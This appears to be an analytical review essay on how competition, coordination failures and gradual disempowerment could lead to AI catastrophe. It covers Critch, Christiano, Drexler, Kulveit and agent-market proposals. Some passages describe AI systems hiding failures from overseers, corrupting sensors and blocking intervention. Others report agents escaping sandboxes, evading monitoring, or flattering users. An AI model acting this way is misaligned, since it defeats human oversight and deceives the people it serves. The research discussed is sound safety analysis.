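Several commenters on Critch's essay doubted that his stories could happen without misaligned AI. Critch had written that the companies only loosely aim to maximize production, and that their true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters left over from training. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy concluded that these systems don't share their owners' goals, which is the ordinary alignment problem.

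Christiano asked when a company aligned with its shareholders would act against them. Such a company would still automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible. Competition would affect how it earned its resources but wouldn't determine how it ultimately used them, so it could still pay dividends. If oxygen were running out, it would try to secure some for its shareholders, and it would explain the danger to the board before the situation became that serious.

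Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined an automated chief executive that meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards never reach an agreement, which Critch called a failure of bargaining.

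Christiano considered this a central example of misalignment. Alignment researchers are trying to prevent AI that satisfies its owner from day to day while drifting further from what she wants. If an AI will do something that leads to her death unless she checks on it, passing her checks doesn't make it aligned.

Another reader suggested that they disagreed about how hard the checks would be. If a small team could realign the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and competition was to blame for the team not doing so. If the checks took a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, calling it nearly aligned would be misleading.

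### The price of caring about people

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about whether companies that looked after people would lose out to competitors. Christiano thought the cost would be tiny. He estimated that if he saved 95% of his income while everyone else saved 99%, his share of the economy would fall by about half by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the loss is closer to a third, and he would still be almost 7,000 times richer than when he started.

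The growth advantage in the earlier table came from automation, and companies that care about people can automate too. Suppose companies that care only about growth expand by 20% a year, while the others spend one twenty-fifth of their growth on people and expand by 19.2%. If the first group starts with 1% of output, it would take almost 700 years to reach half. By then, total output would have grown by a factor of more than 10^52. No economy could grow that much, so something other than this difference in growth rates would decide the outcome long before then.

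Critch agreed that supporting humans would be a small burden in the long run, but thought ignoring human values could be a significant advantage early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares mainly about efficiency and power makes businesses faster. The other culture feels threatened and copies the group's methods. The efficient groups in both cultures then cooperate easily because their aims are simple and similar, while the original cultures fail to agree on how to protect what they value.

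Christiano wanted a concrete example and asked why American manufacturers would share their methods with Chinese ones. He argued that competition would eliminate a company that gave its methods away, because it would do worse than one that sold them. Critch replied that two monopolies might still charge each other less if both benefited. They didn't settle the question, and Critch planned to address the confusions in a new post.

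Christiano's objection is strong, because selection favours companies that make money for themselves, including at the expense of other producers. Critch has a point that people can agree on simple things more easily. A contract for a ton of steel is easy to write, whereas nobody knows how to write one for preserving human values. But this makes protecting people difficult only if protection requires a detailed agreement, and a ban on using up the oxygen would be fairly simple.

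Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought governments would step in. He pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of over $130 trillion. These powers had regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than avoiding extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they and everyone else were about to die. A handful of governments could then force a slowdown.

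Critch estimated at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He believed reasonably good alignment between each AI and its user would remove most of the danger.

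A commenter then described a flash war in which the military AI systems are loyal but incompetent. They sincerely advise their governments to make hair-trigger threats, the governments trust them, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over their weapons to AI that couldn't foresee this. The commenter replied that leaders might trust the AI because it had done well in other areas, and that competition would discourage them from testing it thoroughly. This is the exchange's clearest example of a catastrophe without disloyal AI, but it depends on incompetent AI as well as a dangerous rivalry.

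### Christiano's version of the story

Critch's essay reminded Christiano to publish a similar story he had written a few months earlier. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AI builds factories, manages investments and designs weapons until people can no longer follow what it is doing. They instead judge it by whether their bank balances rise, customers like the products, and cities survive in war games.

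The early failures are easy to see. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can make the city look safe in its communications.

People respond sensibly by penalizing AI systems for frauds that come to light later, adding more cameras and auditing the auditors. Drones could start kidnapping and extorting people, so new rules make it possible to trace each attack to someone responsible. The rules work, although nobody fully understands them. People also train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, but the watchdogs can always produce something frightening, and after a while people can't tell real warnings from false ones.

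Each repair makes it harder for AI to cause a *visible* problem. Eventually the machines corrupt or destroy the sensors and stop anyone who tries to intervene, so all the reports look perfect even though humans are dead or have no power.

For a while, people could still shut everything down and investigate, but here too competition would discourage them. A country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI could show it convincing forecasts of this.

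Still, Christiano insisted in the comments that every machine in his story is misaligned. Each looks for plans that humans will later judge to be good, whether or not they are. The failure doesn't come from interactions among machines that are trying to help people.

Christiano didn't intend the story as his main forecast. It assumes that alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and things turn out worse. He thought real people might quarrel and fail much earlier. He centred the story on a change lasting about three years, and thought it would be much less frightening if people had longer to solve the problems.

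Rohin Shah compared the two stories in his *Alignment Newsletter*. He found both plausible and very similar, except that Critch presents the disaster mainly as a failure of coordination and Christiano as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought greatly reducing either problem would make both stories implausible. He guessed that technical researchers could do slightly more good by working on intent alignment, but that their personal interests should usually matter more in choosing what to work on. Critch agreed with the comparison and with the advice about interests.

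Another reader saw a practical difference between Critch's and Christiano's accounts. Critch's approach makes most sense if people can keep imperfect AI under control indefinitely with good institutions and constant oversight. In Christiano's story, people try this and succeed for a time, but then fail.

### Four causes of failure

The Production Web combines several problems that can also occur separately:

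| Cause | Example | Does it require AI that disobeys its owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Externalities, meaning costs that fall on outsiders | A company drains a river that many others use | No |
| Failed bargaining | Every board wants to slow down, but none will do so alone | No |
| Narrow ownership | A few people own all the automated companies and don't need anyone else | No |
| Hidden misalignment | An AI keeps its owners satisfied while building up resources for something else | Yes |

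Suppose 100 companies, each with one owner, use the same river. A company that diverts water earns $10 million but does $50 million of damage, which falls equally on all 100 owners. Its owner bears $0.5 million of the damage and so gains $9.5 million, whatever the other companies do. But if every company diverts water, each owner earns $10 million and loses $50 million. An AI that faithfully increased its owner's wealth would help produce this result.

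A *good* adviser would also notice that everyone could be $40 million better off, and would propose an agreement. One reader asked Critch why well-aligned chief executives wouldn't do this. They might fail if they couldn't verify that the others were complying, or if antitrust law, which Critch mentions as an obstacle, forbade the agreement. The river is therefore a danger mainly if bargaining also fails.

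Slight misalignment can make bargaining harder. A reader imagined two AI systems that put nine-tenths of their weight on human welfare and one-tenth on controlling resources. In this example, seizing a resource gives one system 10 units of control, takes 10 from the other, and lowers human welfare by 1. The system gains 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, so it seizes the resource. If both systems do this, their gains in control cancel out and human welfare falls by 2, which leaves each system 1.8 worse off. The reader thought such obvious failures were unlikely in very capable AI, because AI should get better at bargaining as it gets better at everything else.

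Narrow ownership is a different problem, because bargaining among the owners doesn't help people who own nothing. Suppose a few people own every automated company, and their AI does exactly what they want. If they choose to replace farmland with solar panels, people without land or wages may go hungry. Christiano's question about aligned shareholders doesn't cover these people. But narrow ownership alone wouldn't kill everyone, unlike the Production Web, because the owners would still protect the air they breathe.

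A company's formal goal can also differ from what its shareholders want. One reader noted that raising the price of a company's shares isn't the same as benefiting the people who own them. Alexander had given a more extreme example, in which a corporation told to maximize shareholder value might destroy South America even if many of its shareholders lived there. An AI that did this would obey the company's charter but fail its owners, so it would be misaligned in Christiano's terms.

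Christiano has the better argument about the Production Web. Its companies have opaque goals and eventually stop benefiting their own shareholders, and Critch doesn't quite show how that could happen if their AI were trying to help. However, Critch's broader idea doesn't depend on that story. AI that does what its owners ask can still harm people through river pollution, arms races and concentrated ownership, and replacing one company or system may change little.

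### OpenAI's pauses as a test

Critch's examples of RAAPs include AI companies "racing to the bottom" on safety, where any company that keeps its standards falls behind. He notes that races to the top have happened in other industries. In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped some of its training for safety reasons, which is a small test of how strong the pressure to race is.

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

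In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI now blocks internet access during this training.

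These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the race scenario, in which competition prevents any company from stopping at all. OpenAI stopped important work without waiting for an agreement with its rivals, and resumed it under stricter rules. In Critch's scenario, by contrast, boards keep removing checks because the checks slow the company down.

A company that pauses briefly and then rejoins its competitors is an example of what Critch means by robustness. OpenAI's quick return is consistent with this, but also with a company finding a fault, repairing it and having no further reason to wait. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know whether OpenAI would have stayed paused if the repairs had taken much longer.

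The pauses also lost OpenAI little ground, because they lasted only 25 days in total. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a company that stopped all progress for that long would fall behind by about one point, or a fifth of a four-month lead. OpenAI probably lost less than that, because much of its work continued. A company that accepts a loss of this size may still be unwilling to give up its whole lead.

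OpenAI was certainly thinking about competition when it announced the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that chief scientist Jakob Pachocki spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency", partly to prepare for similar developments elsewhere. This could mean that OpenAI felt pressure to keep up, or that it wanted defences ready before other developers' models became dangerous.

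The quality of the repairs matters too, since a company under pressure might restart too early. In October, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

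OpenAI also had unusually clear reasons to stop, because its agents had attacked other organizations and people could trace the damage to the company. In Christiano's story, too, people correct the failures they can see. The Production Web is harder to stop because each step makes customers better off, and no single step gives a company an obvious reason to pause.

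## Will people keep the important decisions?

The managers in Critch's stories hand over their work one convenient step at a time. Drexler thought people would stop before handing over the most important decisions, because they would gain little by doing so. Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as keeping a decision.

Suppose a mayor must sign every housing plan in her city before construction can start. She has *formal authority*. She makes an *informed choice* if she understands the plans well enough to pick the one she would want. She has *real influence* if what gets built depends on her pick. A mayor who signs whatever her AI planner puts in front of her has only formal authority. Another mayor might study the plans carefully and understand the choice, but have little influence over the result because the lenders' AI systems will finance only one of them.

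### Drexler's case for human authority

Drexler distinguishes three roles for people in automated AI research. They *participate* by doing some of the steps themselves, which can slow the work down. They *guide* it by setting its aims and judging its results. They *monitor* it by watching, for example, where information and resources go, so they can step in if something looks dangerous. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the research loop, so a company could automate every step without giving them up. Competition for speed would then push companies to reduce only participation.

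He limits this argument to basic research, which he thinks need not affect the world directly. OpenAI's incidents in 2026, the attack on Hugging Face and a research model's later access to the internet, are evidence against that assumption. If research can have outside effects before anyone releases a product, monitors may have to react as fast as the research proceeds.

For decisions outside the laboratory, Drexler separates tactics from strategy. Speed is often critical in tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, and people who insist on making them without automation will lose to people who automate them. In strategy, quality matters more than speed. A strategy can still include very fast responses. American officials have revised their nuclear plans over decades, for example, yet the plans provide for an immediate and overwhelming counterstrike.

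Drexler argues that an AI able to make excellent strategic decisions could instead suggest excellent options. The options would differ in their benefits, risks and other drawbacks, and a person would choose among them. Even a leader in a hurry could skim the list and choose by instinct. Leaders would gain little and risk a great deal by letting the AI choose, so he expects senior people to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged".

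The trade-off is roughly that a leader should let the AI choose only if

gain from letting it choose > chance that its aims are wrong × loss if they are.

Suppose the AI's own choice would be worth 100 and the leader's choice from its list 98, but she would lose 1,000 if she let an AI with the wrong aims decide. She should keep the decision unless she thinks the chance of wrong aims is below 0.2%. This supports Drexler's conclusion as long as people lack high confidence in AI, a condition he sets himself. But after twenty years of good advice, she might put the chance at 0.1%, and by the same calculation she should then hand the decision over. The gain from doing so can also be much larger than 2 when a slightly better choice wins everything, as in bidding for a contract.

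Tactical decisions can also add up to a strategy. A bank's board might set lending policy once a year while the bank's AI approves thousands of loans a day. By the next review, those loans will have helped determine which districts have thriving businesses, and so which policies still make sense.

Leaders have limited attention too. Someone who works 2,500 hours a year can give five hours each to 500 important decisions. If a faster economy produces 50,000 of them, each gets three minutes. Drexler thinks people could approve flexible strategies in advance and that events requiring a sudden change of strategy would be rare. This would save time but give whoever drafts the strategies a great deal of power.

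### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI seizing power. It cites Christiano's essay on measurable proxies and Alexander's on the ascended economy, but its central idea is about human participation. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions couldn't function without them and so have had to look after them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

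It works differently in each domain:

- **The economy** produces coffee for consumers because they have money to spend, which they mostly earn by doing useful work.
- **States** need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats people too badly may find that its police refuse orders.
- **Culture** has depended on human hosts. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them.

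AI could remove all three limits by doing the work, staffing the security forces and spreading ideas. The change may begin before AI can do all this, because firms and students have less reason to invest in skills they expect AI to replace.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have less control over what happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever to make and share traditional art but remain marginal in the countries where they live. In absolute disempowerment, people might struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. They might also lose basic freedoms to a state that no longer serves them and whose laws they can't understand.

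A relatively disempowered democracy might have less crime and better public services. It would still hold elections, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Drexler presents much the same arrangement, with leaders choosing among an AI adviser's suggestions, as a way for people to stay in control.

When people lose influence in one domain, they can also lose it in others. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence governments and public attitudes, and companies that profit from AI could do the same. Attempts to fix the problem in one domain can also move it to another. If AI replaces wages, a government can tax AI companies and pay citizens an income. But citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

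Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. *Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose interest in their citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both monarchies give their citizens extensive benefits but little say in government, so they are better examples of relative disempowerment than of destitution.

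Drexler wrote six years before Kulveit and colleagues, so the following comparison is an inference from the two texts:

| Premise | Drexler | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI could take over nearly all human tasks a little at a time | Accepts | Accept |
| AI can cause serious harm without a single dominant agent | Accepts | Accept |
| Competition pushes people to give up decisions | Mainly tactical ones | At every level |
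| People who choose among an AI's options remain in control | Mostly accepts | Doubt |

Drexler's prediction is also about *senior* decision makers. Even if he is right that presidents and chief executives will want to keep their authority, voters and employees may not keep theirs.

### Owners, rulers and honest advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, argues that someone will stay in charge. People will own the capital when their wages disappear, and they can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, copying them may push those wages down to the cost of computing, and governments can tax whatever is left. It predicts that inequality will be great but that humanity as a whole will keep its power.

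One of the paper's authors replied that both property and taxation depend on the state. The critic pointed out that this is already true. But another participant explained that the consequences of failure would be worse. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on investments may starve if she loses them.

According to a stronger argument in the notes, it seems unlikely that the few dozen people who lead the most important governments and AI companies would all let themselves lose control. If their AI is honest, it will warn them when they are about to lose power, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement.

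The author answered that people can lose real power while keeping formal power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, although he no longer has much say. A government's AI might similarly serve the state as an institution, leaving the people at the top to approve what it does. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and citizens and other officials would resist. Another reply suggested that some leaders would knowingly accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years before AI takes over.

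But Britain's kings didn't lose their power smoothly. A reader pointed out that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and that later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to earlier ones. This looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The reader did think persuasion played some part. The French court, for example, read Voltaire even though he criticized it, because nobody on its own side was as witty.

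AI could produce any number of writers as witty as Voltaire, and the two sides disagree about how much this matters. According to the notes, people with money would still decide which culture succeeds by choosing what to watch and read. The author replied that culture also shapes what those people want. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and treats culture as where disempowerment begins, since people use values they learn from it to govern everything else. The reader who mentioned Voltaire was more hopeful. If wit becomes easy to produce, a group with 1% of the resources might produce material nearly as engaging as everyone else's, and people could choose the side they find more convincing.

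Much of the remaining disagreement is about what aligned AI would do. The notes give a rough guess that a future in which AI is aligned and all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They describe the scenario as more plausible if AI is slightly misaligned, but argue that this condition probably wouldn't last, because slightly misaligned systems might help researchers improve alignment until the problem was gone, while more misaligned ones would sabotage the work. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi instead expects people to keep handing over power even if developers align AI to themselves and their users.

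The critics seem to expect more of alignment than an AI that does what its developer wants. An AI that tells subscribers whatever keeps them subscribed may meet that standard, but it won't warn people who would rather not hear. The notes describe a future in which about twenty leading AI companies compete and most customers choose assistants that play down long-term risks. Honest assistants are still on sale, but a shrinking minority wants them. This is a serious difficulty for Drexler, whose proposal needs leaders to receive honest lists of options. He conceded that competition can favour appealing advice over good advice.

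Giving up decisions could also be good. The notes compare future humans to a ten-year-old with big decisions to make, and suggest that it might be a grave mistake *not* to hand control to a wiser, well-meaning AI. That seems to depend on whether people could take control back. People delegate all the time while keeping the power to change the rules or choose someone else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain it.

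People's power over important decisions depends on what they could do if cooperation broke down. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* roughly defines autonomy as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others act against you. Its example is free trade, which made many goods cheaper for Americans but left even their military supply chains dependent on China. A government that couldn't run its tax office without a particular AI company would have a similar weakness, even if its ministers often overruled the AI in normal times. The essay lists Hanson and Drexler's belief in separate AI services among the ideas that rely too heavily on economics, but acknowledges that economic thinkers did well at predicting how widely AI would spread and how much investment it would attract.

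### Would people push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process, so they describe a society moving towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would organize and fight over AI, perhaps before it became very powerful. He expects beliefs about AI to have large effects, much as customers' fear can ruin a sound bank in a bank run. He calls a sudden social change caused by the expectation of transformative AI a "social singularity".

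This is a fair criticism of how the scenarios unfold, although Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They doubt it because companies and governments that benefit from AI could use their growing power against the opposition. Resistance also might not be beneficial, as Jedlička's own emphasis on major conflict suggests.

A simple model with invented numbers can show why the strength of the resistance matters. Suppose AI directly removes the same share of human influence in the economy, culture and the state. Each domain then passes on half of its total loss to each of the other two. If people can always win back half of what they have lost, the losses settle where

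direct loss = ½ × total loss.

But people need influence to recover influence. If their ability to win it back shrinks in proportion to what they have left, then

direct loss = ½ × total loss × (1 − total loss).

| Direct loss in each domain | Total loss if people's ability to recover stays the same | Total loss if that ability shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% | 28% |
| 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
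| 13% | 26% | Everything |

With a direct loss of 5%, the shrinking ability to recover hardly matters. At 13%, the second equation has no solution, so losses grow until nothing is left. The spillovers are deliberately large, and weaker ones would leave more room for recovery. Still, the model shows how resistance that works well for years can fail after a small further change.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving most work on the problem until later, because people would have time to understand a gradual change and could use powerful AI to help them respond. That is good advice if people remain able to respond. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that economics, law and political science make bad futures look less likely, but that liberal institutions may need radical changes to accommodate AI.

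How well institutions work today also matters. Kulveit and colleagues assume that they serve people fairly well, though imperfectly. As *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* points out, the argument depends on institutions serving people well enough to keep the means of correction working. If people already struggle to agree on what has gone wrong, they may start closer to the bottom of the table than Kulveit and colleagues assume.

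### What people already delegate

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that such figures can mix up helpful and harmful uses. If AI writes all of a company's code and the programmers still get the software they wanted, they may have lost nothing important. The hundredfold growth in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to AI coding shows that its staff have delegated much more tactical work, but it doesn't show who decides what the research is for.

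A better test is to give overseers some AI decisions that they ought to reject. Suppose two hospital managers each approve 95% of an AI's staffing plans, and someone then adds 20 dangerous plans. If one manager rejects 18 of them and the other rejects 2, only the first is really checking, which their approval rates didn't show. A commenter noted that overseers can also spot a mistake but fail to act because they fear liability or respond too slowly. The test therefore measures informed choice better than it measures real influence.

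Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for lost influence in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Two of the researchers had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study counts people as disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that aren't truly their own, or act against their values. For instance, someone who wants to save a forest might send a public comment that an AI wrote for her and that doesn't express her view.

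An automated system rated each conversation for its *potential* to cause such harm. The most common severe risk, that of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent its messages word for word. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

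Moderate or severe cases became more common in user-submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect a change in who was giving feedback, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about the cause. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its assistant on such ratings could unintentionally encourage people to hand over their judgment.

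These results suggest that pressure for speed isn't the only reason people give up decisions. Users deciding how to answer a partner had time to think, as leaders would in Drexler's scenario, but some still asked for a script. A president, however, has more at stake than most of these users, and has human advisers who would notice and object if the president gave up decisions.

Sharma and colleagues also cite signs that British MPs use AI to help write speeches. Politicians have long relied on speechwriters, so this is weak evidence about who decides how they vote. A more direct test of Drexler's prediction would be to plant flawed options in the lists that AI gives to boards and cabinets, and see whether anyone objects.

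## Is competition among AI services a safeguard or a danger?

A board that gets its options from one AI adviser can ask a rival company's adviser to look for flaws in them. Competition then helps the board keep real control of its decision. But competition may also have taught both advisers to tell boards what they like to hear, and pushed both companies to release their products before testing them properly. People use the same word for several processes that work quite differently:

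| Form of competition | How a company wins | Likely effect | Who emphasizes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for customers | It offers a better or cheaper service | Lower prices, and customers can leave a bad supplier | Hanson |
| Rivalry between checkers | It finds faults in someone else's work | Errors and deception come to light | Drexler |
| A race | It gets there first or grows fastest | Anyone who stops to take care falls behind | Critch |

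None of these writers uses this classification, so the last column is inferred from what they recommend. A single market can contain all three processes. Competition for customers turns into a race when customers can see a service's price and speed but not how carefully its developers tested it.

### Markets made of software

Drexler favoured competition between programs long before he wrote about CAIS. In 1988 he and the computer scientist Mark Miller proposed agoric computing, named after the *agora*, the ancient Greek marketplace. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson describes the idea as dividing software into many small modules that provide services, each with its own resources and property rights.

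Suppose a mapping module needs more memory. It has to pay for it with what it earns selling maps to other modules. If a rival can draw the same maps with half the memory, it can charge less, and the first module loses work until somebody improves it. No central program has to understand how either module works. Property rights also limit the damage from a faulty or malicious module, because it can't use or alter other modules' property without permission. Miller later built on these ideas in his work on computer security.

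Prices in a market of AI modules reflect only the costs that each module has to pay. If a mapping module fills a shared database with junk, it slows everyone else's searches but loses nothing. It may also save memory by leaving out footpaths, and customers won't notice the omission until they need a footpath.

Hanson observes that many people worry less about an economy of small firms, whose actions seem more visible and more constrained by competition. He argues that anyone who thinks large AI firms are dangerous should give priority to removing the things that make technology firms large today. He lists four:

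- Companies in a patent pool license their patents to one another. An outsider with few patents to offer may have to pay for what the members get almost free.
- Complying with a regulation can cost a firm of ten people nearly as much as a firm of ten thousand.
- Governments tax and regulate exchanges between firms but not within them. If purchases between firms carried a 5% tax, a business that bought $1 million of AI services a year could save $50,000 by taking over its supplier.
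- New network industries lack common carriers, companies that must serve everyone on the same terms, as a telephone company must connect calls to its rivals' customers.

These changes would help small suppliers, but they would not lower the high cost of training a leading model. A common-carrier rule comes closest to addressing that cost, because it could require the owner of such a model to sell access to everyone on equal terms. Hundreds of small firms could then build services on it. They would compete on price and design, but they would share the model's blind spots and so be poor checks on one another.

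### Rivals as checks and defences

Drexler counts competition and adversarial checks among the advantages of CAIS over a single powerful agent. He says that these advantages mitigate the problem of controlling such an agent but do not solve it. A checker also needs different incentives from an ordinary supplier. Suppose a client pays a critic $100 for each real fault it reports and fines it $20 for each false alarm. If the critic thinks a suspected fault has probability *p* of being real, reporting it pays when

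100*p* > 20(1 − *p*),

so the critic will report anything with more than a one-in-six chance of being a fault. Raising the fine to $100 would make it wait until the chance was above one half. But if the supplier whose work is under review chooses the critic, the critics that find the least will get the most business.

A single firm or government could create this kind of rivalry by running opposing services and rewarding each for exposing the other's mistakes. This helps explain how Drexler can value adversarial checks and still consider his model compatible with strong centralization. However, a sole owner can switch off a service whose criticism becomes inconvenient. Rival services can protect the owner from error, but protecting other people from the owner requires rival owners or an authority above the owner.

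Drexler also hopes that security services will be ready before anyone builds a dangerous agent. The defenders would then start with more resources and could prepare without opposition, so even a superintelligent agent that didn't share human values might not be able to destabilize the world.

Competition could lead to dangerous agents before defences against them are ready. Suppose good defences take three years to build once the necessary services exist. If rivalry between developers leads one of them to build a dangerous agent after two years, the defenders won't be ready. Suppliers competing for customers may also sell the same services to attackers. Drexler's argument therefore supports having many checkers more clearly than it supports selling every service as widely and quickly as possible.

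### Lowering the pressure

Critch considers two ways to prevent something like his Production Web. One is to make sure that every AI system and company strongly prefers not to push humans aside. The other is to reduce competitive pressure on production to a more "tolerable level" and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways for companies to interact. He thinks the two approaches are complementary and arguably both necessary. He leaves open what level would be tolerable in each industry and what would convince the people affected that a new arrangement was more cooperative.

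Limits on lorry drivers' hours, for example, reduce competitive pressure. Haulage firms still compete on price and reliability, but none can win business by keeping its drivers on the road all night. A compulsory three-month test before the release of a powerful model could work similarly. Every developer would be delayed by the same three months, so a careful one wouldn't fall behind a careless one by testing. The rule would give much less protection against rivals in countries that hadn't adopted it.

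Critch describes avoiding dangerous processes as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules will lead self-interested participants to a desired result. Agoric computing also applies mechanism design, so its supporters and Critch can agree that rules matter while disagreeing about which ones are missing. Hanson mostly proposes removing rules that favour size, whereas Critch wants new rules that make restraint less of a disadvantage.

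Critch endorses competition to regulate AI, an idea that comes from a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for a market in regulation. A government sets safety goals and licenses private regulators. AI companies must buy oversight from one of them, and the regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting the goals. If one regulator fails, others can take over its clients, so the protection doesn't depend on any particular organization. But the regulators rely on the companies they oversee for business, and those companies will choose the least demanding regulator unless the government can measure safety well enough to take away a lax regulator's licence.

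Some protective processes don't involve a market. Critch agrees with the computer scientist Tom Dietterich that AI safety should learn from high-reliability organizations, which manage dangerous work with very few accidents. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even a junior sailor who notices a hazard can stop a landing, and this works no matter who is on duty.

### Proposals for markets of AI agents

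Researchers have begun to design such rules for AI agents that trade with one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify these agents' markets by whether people designed them and by how easily events inside them affect the human economy, which they call permeability. They think the world is on course for a large, highly permeable market that nobody planned. A sudden crash among trading agents could then cost ordinary people their savings. No single company can prevent this, because permeability depends on what everyone does.

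One of their suggestions is to give agents a separate currency that people can exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. Another, meant to address inequality between users, adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin in which everyone starts with the same budget and bids for resources in an auction. Each person's agent might receive 100 credits to spend on computing time, data and specialized tools. One agent could spend 80 to get an urgent answer first, while another waits and spends 80 on a rare dataset. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

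Equal budgets remove the advantage of wealth but not that of a better assistant. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, and they admit that such assistants might also bid more cleverly. A person could also cheat by creating a thousand fake users, each with 100 credits. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human.

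The paper also suggests "mission economies", in which the currency rewards progress on a public goal, such as sharing water fairly in a farming district. Critics of similar government programmes say officials oversimplify goals and favour particular industries, and an agent market would inherit both problems. The paper recommends testing such ideas in small, supervised pilots first.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a second paper from largely the same group at Google DeepMind, builds directly on Drexler's model. In it, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that general intelligence could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, and that people might not notice when it did. They propose four layers of protection, namely market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole market, and outside regulation. They hope that the layers will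 mostly fail in different ways, so that one catches what another misses. Several of the measures change what competition rewards:

| Problem | Proposed measure | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checks make careful agents slower and more expensive | Certificates for which buyers will pay extra | Nobody can always estimate the risks of a complex task in advance |
| An agent fills a shared database with repetitive material | A fee that rises with the amount of repetition | Some repetition is useful |
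| Agents flood the market with offers and probes | A tiny tax on each interaction | The tax could discourage useful exchanges too |
| An agent causes harm and has nothing to lose | A deposit that it forfeits for malicious or negligent work | An independent overseer has to judge the work correctly |
| One group of agents gains too much computing power | Taxes and limits on concentration | Whoever enforces the limits becomes powerful |

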